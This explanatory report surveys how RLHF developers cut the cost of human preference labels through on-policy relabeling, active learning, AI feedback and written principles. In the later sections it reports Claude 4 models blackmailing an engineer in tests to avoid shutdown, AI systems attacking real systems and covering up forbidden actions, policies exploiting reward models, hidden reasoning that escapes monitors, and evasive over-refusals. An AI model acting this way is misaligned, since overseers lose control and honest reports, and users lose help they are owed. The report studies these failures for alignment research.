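The usual remedy is to collect on-policy labels again and retrain the reward model. In the Atari experiments, labeling started with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent and continued throughout training at a decreasing rate. The reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had stopped using almost half of them. Christiano and colleagues dropped the older labels so that new ones, which might cover unfamiliar situations, would carry enough weight.

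Ziegler and colleagues tested how much fresh labels helped when training language models. In one version, people labeled only outputs of the starting model. In the other, labeling continued during training, with three-quarters of the later labels due by the halfway point, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh labels made no difference for story continuations, but they helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where people preferred the policy trained with them in 64% or 71% of cases (the paper gives both figures). The researchers suggest that the story tasks may have been different because they needed so little data. They also caution that training runs varied a lot, and that repeating each one with human labelers was too expensive.

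Later projects collected labels in batches, which are easier to manage. InstructGPT was only partly on-policy, since most of its comparisons came from models trained by imitation and only some from models already trained with RLHF. Meta was stricter about this, collecting labels every week, in 14 batches, and training five successive versions of its chatbot with RLHF. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on the outputs of a new version, so Meta gathered new preferences on the latest models before each round of training. It also kept public comparisons of other models' outputs in its training data because they did no harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

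It is possible to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds from the curve for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer divides the total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Every round contributes the value of the curve at d/k, and adding up the k rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of fresh labels. At a fixed distance from the starting model, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same benefit. If every round needs the same number of labels, each doubling requires twice as many new labels as the one before. Gao and colleagues point out that the new rounds correct errors on unfamiliar outputs but not the ordinary noise that lowers α.

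The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated rounds. Under the formula, the highest achievable quality grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That can't continue indefinitely, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

This leaves open how much better a fresh label is than another old one. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues derived applies when developers choose all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about which outputs are good. In on-policy labeling, earlier labels shape the policy that produces the next pairs, so returns might diminish more slowly. The researchers list this kind of adaptive collection as a question for future work.

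### Human preference labels in 2025 and 2026

Public information about the data developers collect is less complete than it was in 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and use data in training, describes in detail how Meta turned preferences into training data for Llama 2, but found no related information in the follow-up work. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are therefore a poor guide to what a leading developer uses today.

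Researchers still pay people for new comparisons, including comparisons of much longer outputs. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators saw pairs of AI-written research reports side by side, had to choose one from each pair, and wrote one to three sentences explaining the main reason. This takes more work than choosing the better of two short answers, but it gives the researchers more information about each choice.

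Other projects reuse human labels that someone else has paid for. *RightDiff* (November 2026), a paper on training reward models, drew on about 109,000 comparisons from four public collections. One of them, HelpSteer3, contains human preferences with written explanations by professional annotators, and the researchers also used part of it to check their model's reasoning against those explanations. Another collection required no human judgments of this kind, because its creators made each pair by inserting bugs into a working program.

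People may still be needed even where AI feedback supplies most of the training labels, because checking whether a reward model agrees with people requires asking them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several sets of test comparisons released in 2025 for writing, conversation, coding and other tasks. Some used a majority vote of several people, some used a single rater, and one used upvotes on social media.

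*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for training a reward model, with three annotators per pair, and prices each human comparison at $2 to $5. The dataset would cost between $200,000 and $2.5 million, or three times as much if the price covers only one annotator. These figures are rules of thumb, not records of a real project, but they suggest that a dataset much larger than that of Stiennon and colleagues is now an ordinary expense, at least for tasks that annotators can judge quickly.

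Reward models removed the need for people to judge every output, but not the need for fresh labels. As a policy improves, it starts to produce outputs that no one has judged, and the reward model's scores are most likely to be wrong for those outputs. Developers can delay the next round of labeling by stopping training earlier, but they give up some of the improvement.

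## Getting more from each human label

Every round of training needs new labels, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same results from fewer of them. The savings are largest when judgments are expensive. In the earlier example, using a tenth as many labels would save $45,000 on a $50,000 round of quick comparisons, but $18 million on a $20 million round of expert ones.

### Learning from unlabeled attempts

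*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its true reward on only a few of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. Suppose the report summarizer writes 1,000 summaries, and an expert reads the full report to score just ten. The summarizer could still learn from the other 990 by estimating their scores. To do this, it would look for easily measured features that went with high scores among the ten, such as whether a summary covers every chapter or whether its figures appear in the report.

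*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to robots, which need experience in many situations where their reward often can't be measured. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called the paper's method the first tractable algorithm for the problem.

RLHF with a reward model is similar, except that people compare outputs instead of scoring them. Both methods require deciding which outputs people should judge. Picking them at random is simplest, but the system might learn more from well-chosen ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the training procedure selects which problems to have labeled.

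### Asking about uncertain cases

Active learning, or choosing the most informative questions, works very well on simple problems. Suppose labelers accept summaries up to a certain length and reject anything longer, and the limit is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 words. Asking about a 500-word summary rules out half the possibilities, and each further question halves what remains, so ten questions are enough to find the limit. Asking about random lengths would take roughly 1,000 questions to reach the same precision, because earlier answers would already settle most of them. *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT CSAIL course notes, gives the general pattern for a simple case like this. After n labels, the error is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ with active learning, compared with 1/n with random sampling.

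Human preferences are messier than this. Quality depends on more than length, and labelers often disagree, so one mistaken answer could send the search into the wrong half. Large models are also expensive to retrain after every label, so developers usually have to choose a whole batch of questions before they know any of the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tried active learning in their 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. They typically trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than picking pairs at random. They called their measure of uncertainty crude and thought it would be better to estimate how valuable the answer to each question would be. Reward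 models may disagree about a bizarre clip, for example, even if the policy will never do anything like it again.

### What pretraining already supplies

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, has probably saved more labels than any rule for choosing questions. The 2017 agents started from random settings and needed thousands of comparisons to learn a single Atari game. GPT-2 could already write English, so Ziegler and colleagues used their 5,000 labels only to teach it which kind of English people wanted. Askell and colleagues prompted a language model with sample conversations, which required no preference labels.

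These projects differ in too many ways to calculate exactly how many labels were saved. But 5,000 comparisons are probably too few to teach an untrained network to write sentences, which it would need to learn before it could write cheerful ones.

Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an early work on alignment, recommended against assuming that progress in unsupervised learning, which includes this kind of text prediction, would make AI much easier to control. That advice was about control in general, and it may still be right about the harder parts, such as knowing what a model has learned internally. But unsupervised learning has greatly reduced the number of labels needed.

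Pretraining may also leave less for active learning to improve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection on four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, an AI judge labeled some of the pairs, and the model learned directly from those preferences. Active selection chose prompts where the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle of choosing and learning took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

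Active selection did make training more stable for Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models. With random pairs and one of the judges, its average score on general tests fell by 9.55 points because some training runs collapsed, whereas with active selection it barely changed. Stronger models benefited much less. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need so little steering that almost any varied set of their own answers is enough. They tested only one selection rule and no models above 7 billion parameters, so this evidence is only suggestive.

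### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports a much larger benefit. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of the language model Gemma with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, math and other subjects. The model wrote two or more answers to each prompt, and a simulated human chose between two of them. The researchers compared four ways of running RLHF:

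| Method | Model that writes the answers | When training happens | Pair for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels arrive | Two random answers |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Two random answers |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Every 64 labels | The most informative two out of 16 |

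Periodic training works better with shorter periods, but retraining from scratch each time then takes too much computing power. Online training avoids this by slightly adjusting both the reward model and the policy after each batch.

Earlier versions of online RLHF had a serious problem, which was that the policy improved for a while and then got dramatically worse. Asghari and colleagues fixed this with what they call an affirmative nudge. In their method, the policy learns from an answer in proportion to a signal:

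$$\text{signal} = P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

P(A ≻ B) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. Suppose the reward model gives A a 70% chance. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With a nudge of 0.01, the signals become +0.21 and −0.19, so training encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one. This change prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

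To choose informative pairs of answers, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, which made it less than 5% larger. Each network gives its own estimate of how good an answer is. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and a person labels the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.

Choosing pairs on which the networks disagree is different from choosing close calls. If all 100 networks give A a 50% chance of winning, they agree that the answers are about equally good. If half give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label will show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

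Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training on 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

### How far to trust the result

The tenfold figure compares the best of the four methods with the worst. Even without active selection, online training did much better than offline training, so part of the gain comes from labeling fresh answers. Developers who already collect labels in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, get some of that benefit, so switching would reduce the number of labels they need by less than a factor of ten.

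The simulated human is a bigger concern. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, then chose between them at random with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model being trained assumes the same formula, which real people may not follow. The simulator also judged the final policies, so the experiment shows that the method quickly learns what the simulator prefers, but not that people would like the results equally well.

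Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's choices are more complex than anything the smaller models produce, so the results are more likely to hold for people. This is reasonable, but people also get tired and misread things. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared real labelers with an error-free program. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they did better. On Atari games, the program often roughly matched the human labelers' results with 40% fewer labels.

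Less useful labels wouldn't necessarily reduce the tenfold saving, because they would also make offline training worse. The saving would shrink if people made more mistakes on the pairs that active selection picks, or took longer to judge them. If those pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold reduction in labels would be only a fivefold reduction in hours. Experiments with a simulator can't measure this extra time, because the simulator labels every pair immediately.

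Waiting for people could also slow down training. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take about 312 batches, and the system can't choose the next batch until people have labeled the current one. If each batch takes half an hour, labeling takes about six and a half days of continuous work. If each comparison takes an expert four hours, labeling takes about seven months of normal working days, even with 64 experts working in parallel.

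The paper's most dramatic claim is that a million labels with the new method would match a billion labels with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate against the starting model after n labels. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method, and a higher b means faster improvement. Since the experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

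The projection is also sensitive to small errors in b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as high for exploration as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as high, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

A huge saving in labels can also correspond to a small improvement in quality. Under the square-root rule that Aouad and colleagues found, going from 200,000 labels to a billion would increase the improvement from training by only about 30%. If offline training improves that slowly, a slightly better method can be credited with saving hundreds of millions of labels, even though no developer would have bought that many.

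### Close calls or clear differences

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful to label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labeling pairs where the reward model is unsure which response is better. If a model estimates that summary A is better than summary B by somewhere between two and ten points, it doesn't need a label to rank A first. A label is more useful when the estimated difference is between −0.1 and +0.1, because the model could easily pick the wrong summary even though its estimate is more precise.

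They prove that the difference can be large in an artificial case with d independent pairs, where all but one are easy and the last has a small quality difference ε. A rule that only reduces uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, 100 pairs with ε = 0.1 would require 10,000 labels under the first rule and 200 under theirs. Their method also improved on existing ones in tests with real preference datasets.

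A November 2025 comparison of sampling strategies also favors comparing closely matched items. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated ranking 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items whose comparison is hardest to predict, an idea borrowed from chess tournaments that match players with similar results. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach, random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to do better, so Swiss InfoGain saved about 86% of the comparisons.

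That saving is probably weak evidence about RLHF. A hundred items make only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 comparisons would mean judging each pair three or four times. A reward model also has to score outputs that no one has compared, which the simulation didn't test. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to assemble better training data, not as a replacement for the reward model.

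Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the opposite when they trained language models directly on preferences. They collected answers from 30 models and used an AI judge to label one pair per prompt. Two rules for choosing pairs with large differences in quality raised average test scores by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for pairs with the most uncertain outcome. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random ones.

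The goal of training may explain part of this disagreement. A reward model that has to rank every pair correctly needs labels for the difficult ones. A policy that learns directly from preferences needs clear examples of good and bad answers, which two nearly identical answers don't provide. But the training goal can't be the whole explanation, because when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models, choosing the most uncertain pairs did about as well as choosing randomly, and their rules for finding large differences did at least as well. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final language model.

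Oh and colleagues' result is also puzzling, because they too looked for large differences but gained almost nothing. Their pairs came from a single model, whose answers to a prompt are often of similar quality. Answers from 30 different models vary much more, so a selection rule can find larger differences among them. The sixfold saving that Melikidze and colleagues report is therefore less relevant to on-policy labeling, where all the answers come from the policy itself.

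Another option is to change what the policy writes, so there are better pairs to choose from. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the policy a bonus for answers unlike those in past comparisons. In the simplest case, with one feature, the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n comparisons, so the bonus for the hundredth comparison of the same kind is about a tenth of the bonus for the first. They report better results than several existing methods with the same amount of feedback. Their theory assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features, which is unlikely to be exactly true of human preferences.

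### Tests with real experts

Google's advertising division has tested active learning with human experts, though for classifying ads rather than for RLHF. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system for detecting ads that break the company's rules, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large collection of ads from a written description of the problem. The system then finds very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. The model learns from the experts' answers, and the process repeats.

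Cohen's kappa measures agreement between labelers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the easier of two tasks, a model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 against experts after training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and 0.56 after training on about 450 expert labels. On the harder task, about 250 expert labels raised its score from 0.23 to 0.38. Experts agreed with one another at around 0.8, so the model was still far from matching them.

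The experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people labeling them. Crowd workers' labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41, so better labels could account for much of the improvement. Krause and Chang report that expert agreement has to exceed 0.8 for the method to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Choosing the ads surely mattered too, since fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, and experts who labeled 450 random ads would see at most about four examples. Preference comparisons don't have this problem of rare examples, so there is less to gain from active selection.

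A smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about equally well with either set of labels. Google reports even larger savings, up to 10,000-fold, for the bigger models it uses in production. This fits the idea that a model must learn a lot before a few hundred good labels can help it.

The method could save money even with expensive experts. The easier task used about 650 ads for training and testing combined, or roughly 1,300 judgments with two experts per ad. Each judgment could cost up to 77 times as much as a crowd worker's label without raising the total cost.

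Developers can also get more from a label by asking an easier question. Google Research reported in 2025 that raters checking AI answers about health took less than half as long and agreed with one another more when they answered a tailored set of precise yes-or-no questions instead of rating the answers on a scale. The study tested this method for evaluation, not training, and the method reduces the hours per judgment rather than the number of judgments.

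### Smaller budgets or more training

A developer that needs fewer labels can spend less on them, or spend the same amount and train a better model. These studies measure how much a model learns from a given number of labels, and none reports how a company's labeling budget changed. The rise from thousands of comparisons in 2017 to more than a million in *Llama 2* suggests that developers mostly chose more training over lower spending, at least until 2023. Asghari and colleagues likewise emphasize how much a million labels could achieve, rather than how cheaply a developer could match today's performance.

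Needing fewer labels can also make it practical to retrain more often. Krause and Chang value small datasets partly because Google's ad policies change and new kinds of unsafe ads keep appearing. When a few hundred labels are enough, Google can retrain its models each time this happens. Each round then needs fewer human judgments, though there may be more rounds.

For tasks that need experts, a tenfold saving might determine whether a developer collects human judgments at all. Even with that saving, a round of comparisons like the one in the earlier example would take experts 20,000 hours.

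## Cheaper substitutes for paid raters: AI feedback, written principles and user ratings

Another way to reduce the cost is to use cheaper judges. A language model can compare two outputs for a few cents, and a chatbot's users sometimes rate its answers for free. Both mainly lower w, the hourly wage in the cost formula. They also let a developer get new labels almost as soon as the policy changes. However, cheaper judges may make systematic mistakes, and people are needed to find them.

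### How a model supplies a label

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares outputs in place of human raters. To label a pair of summaries, a developer gives the model instructions, the original text and both summaries, and asks which summary is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had the model answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probability of each answer. A probability of 60% for summary 1 also shows how close the choice was, which a single human click does not. A reward model can learn from these probabilities much as it learns from people's choices, and the rest of training is the same as in RLHF.

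The order of the summaries can affect which one the model prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest of their three labeling models picked whichever summary was in the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. They asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the model gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60%.

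### Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of AI feedback comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so it would readily answer dangerous requests. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised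 against hacking.

The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle picked at random. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

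The second stage replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with a model's. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a single reward model to both sets, and trained the policy on its scores.

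People therefore still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. Human labels had also shaped the model that wrote the critiques and revisions. To test the results, crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons between 24 versions of the models.

In these tests, the crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on AI feedback to be significantly more harmless than an older one trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the older assistant often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers since collecting them. It had originally asked workers only which answer was more harmful or harmless, which rewarded evasion. For the new tests, it told them to prefer answers that explained the objection over equally harmless but evasive ones.

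That mismatch also illustrates the best argument for written principles. Once Anthropic decided that evasive answers were bad, its old harmlessness labels were partly wrong, and correcting them would have meant paying people to judge again. With AI feedback, a developer can edit a sentence in the principles and have the model relabel everything. Bai and colleagues did something like this after finding that too much training made their assistant scold users and add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, although they judged this only by reading samples.

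The preachy answers are also a case of overoptimization. AI feedback makes labels cheaper, but the policy can still exploit a reward model trained on those labels.

### Cost and quality of AI labels

Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested AI labels against human ones under equal conditions on three tasks, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. For each task, they trained one policy with human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People judged how both compared with a baseline model that had no reinforcement learning.

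| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred over the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked both policies about equally. Both also wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to favor length. Adjusting for length lowered their summarization win rates to 61% and 59%, so the AI labels still worked about as well as the human ones.

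The cost estimate is simple enough to reproduce. Developers pay for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word. An average prompt had 830 tokens, the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers asked every question twice. Using OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, they calculated

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

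Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of a human label from the price of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A rater had to read 304 words, so each label would cost about $0.67. At their prices, labeling the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000 with AI and $122,000 with human raters, if the conversations were as long as the Reddit posts in their study.

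The elevenfold difference leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labeling model. It also depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests $2 to $5 per human comparison, which would make the AI label 33 to 83 times cheaper. Either way, the price of the AI label itself is not much of an obstacle for short texts.

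The best labeling setup also agreed well with people, matching human choices on 78% of summaries, while people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. But Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs where the human rater was confident, which are presumably easier to get right, so the 78% is a little less impressive than it looks. Agreement fell to 74% with the medium-sized labeling model and 63% with the smallest.

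Adding a detailed definition of a good summary to the prompt, and asking the model to explain its reasoning first, also raised agreement from 76% to 78%. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with this prompt over those from a policy trained with the simpler prompt 59% of the time. This was a single comparison between two policies, but it suggests that time spent on the wording can benefit all the labels the model produces.

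AI feedback can also address the problem of outdated labels. In a variant called direct RLAIF, the labeling model scores each new output from 1 to 10 during training, so there is no reward model to go out of date. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeler, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same model's labels were used to train a reward model. The policy also improved at giving helpful replies, even though the model scoring them was identical to the policy at the start of training. But the labeling model has to run on every output, so a developer spends more on computing to save human time and rounds of labeling.

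### Turning instructions for raters into a reward

A developer that pays people to label safety data already has to write detailed instructions for them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, gives a simplified example of such instructions for requests the model should refuse. A response earns 7 points if it gives a short apology and says the model can't help. It loses one point for each undesirable feature, such as judgmental language. Any response containing disallowed content gets 1 point.

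OpenAI's method gives rules like these to a model instead of a rater. It breaks them into simple propositions about an answer, such as whether it apologizes or sounds judgmental. A second, much simpler model turns these features into a safety score, which the developer adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. In its simplest form, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

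where each f is the labeling model's estimate that one proposition is true, and w is the number of points it adds or subtracts. Changing how strongly the policy avoids lecturing then requires adjusting one weight. People write the rules in either case, so the saving comes from the thousands of judgments that follow.

*Constitutional AI* and rule-based rewards both use a written text to judge outputs, and the model being trained never has to learn what the text says. *Deliberative alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, instead trains the model to reason from a written policy before it answers. If a user asks for a fake prescription, for example, the model would work out what its safety policy says about fraud and then decide how to reply. If this works, the written policy can guide answers to requests that nobody anticipated, whereas labels help with such requests only as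 far as the reward model generalizes from them.

Models may keep some of their earlier behavior after this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to their base models. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its own models that year.

### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

By 2026, developers were using models to write training examples as well as to compare answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic used its own model this way to fix a serious failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data meant to make those models helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. The researchers concluded that in situations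 this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction.

The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that tempted an AI to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal. An AI judge then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even worse, probably because that model judged these situations poorly.

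Better reasoning in the examples helped much more. The researchers gave Claude instructions about honesty and respect for human decisions when it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant's actions in the examples were as good as before, but now it explained the ethical reasons for them. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

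In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Claude drafted each question, improved it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude in view. This dataset reduced misbehavior as much as the large set of test-like scenarios did, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The final rewrite was essential to this result, as the misbehavior rate was 19% without it.

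Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, all written by language models. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues used a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of bad behavior, to see what carried over to different situations. Models trained on the advice conversations or the constitutional documents did better on the audit. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior there, even though it had nearly eliminated misbehavior on the original test. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer. Anthropic had trained one released model, Claude Sonnet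 4.5, on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results are strong evidence that not every new kind of situation needs its own human labels. A few million tokens of model-written advice improved behavior in situations the advice never mentioned. But people still wrote the constitution, designed the tests and worked through many versions of the datasets. Kutasov and colleagues call this repeated revision one of the most important parts of the work, but they do not estimate how many hours it took.

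Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take.

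The two accounts are partly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalization when they trained on test-like scenarios, and they warned that their better methods might become less effective as models became more capable. Their experiments used older models, and their audits checked a limited set of failures. But Anthropic had applied these methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, so Lindsey's assessment comes after the methods had been in regular use for some time. It seems that written principles and model-written examples can generalize much better than a narrow set of demonstrations, but not well enough for developers to stop looking for new failures.

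### When the labeler and the checker make the same mistake

A labeling model has usually been trained on human labels through its own RLHF, so it can copy those raters' tastes instead of judging independently. It also has biases of its own, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy trained on AI labels may amplify these biases. For medicine, law and employment, they still consider trained human experts the gold standard.

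The usual check measures how often the model agrees with people, but this can hide errors they share. Suppose a model and a human checker each pick the right summary 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs, and the disagreements reveal most of the errors. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and the labels appear perfect even though 10% are wrong. For example, both might prefer the fluent summary of the 400-page report because neither noticed the doubled budget on page 212.

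*Teaching Claude Why* is open to the same concern. Claude wrote the scenarios and the answers, AI judges filtered them, and an automated audit measured part of the result. A blind spot shared by all these steps would be hard to detect from inside the process. The researchers did take differences between models into account, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice conversations because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove.

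It may also become harder for a labeling model to see what it needs to judge. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A person or model that judges by reading only the answer and the written reasoning will miss more of what led to the answer.

Many developers therefore have reason to keep some human labels and choose carefully where to use them. *Constitutional AI* used people to judge helpfulness and a model to judge harm. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, instead assigns each comparison to either a person or a model.

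Developers could save a lot of money by having a model label every pair and sending people only the pairs it is unsure about. The position test is one possible way to find these, since a model that changes its answer when the order of the summaries changes is unsure. With the largest labeling model in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 18% of pairs would go to people. The average label would cost about $0.18, including the cost of running the model on every pair, compared with $0.67 for an all-human dataset. But a model that prefers the wrong summary in both orders would never trigger a human check, so a developer would also need to send people a random sample of the pairs where the model's answer didn't change.

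Such a sample can also help to correct a known kind of bias. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pairs and picks the longer summary 70% of the time, while people who judge a random 1,000 of the same pairs pick the longer one 60% of the time. The developer learns that the model is biased toward length by about ten percentage points, give or take three, and can adjust for it, but no statistical method can remove a bias that the human labels share. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that researchers have studied how to combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a few high-quality human ones, and have proved conditions under which this recovers what people prefer.

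Simply adding AI labels to human ones may not help much. Lee and colleagues trained a summarization policy on both, and people preferred its summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. They suggested that it might work better to train on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, or to collect far more AI labels than human ones, but they did not test either idea.

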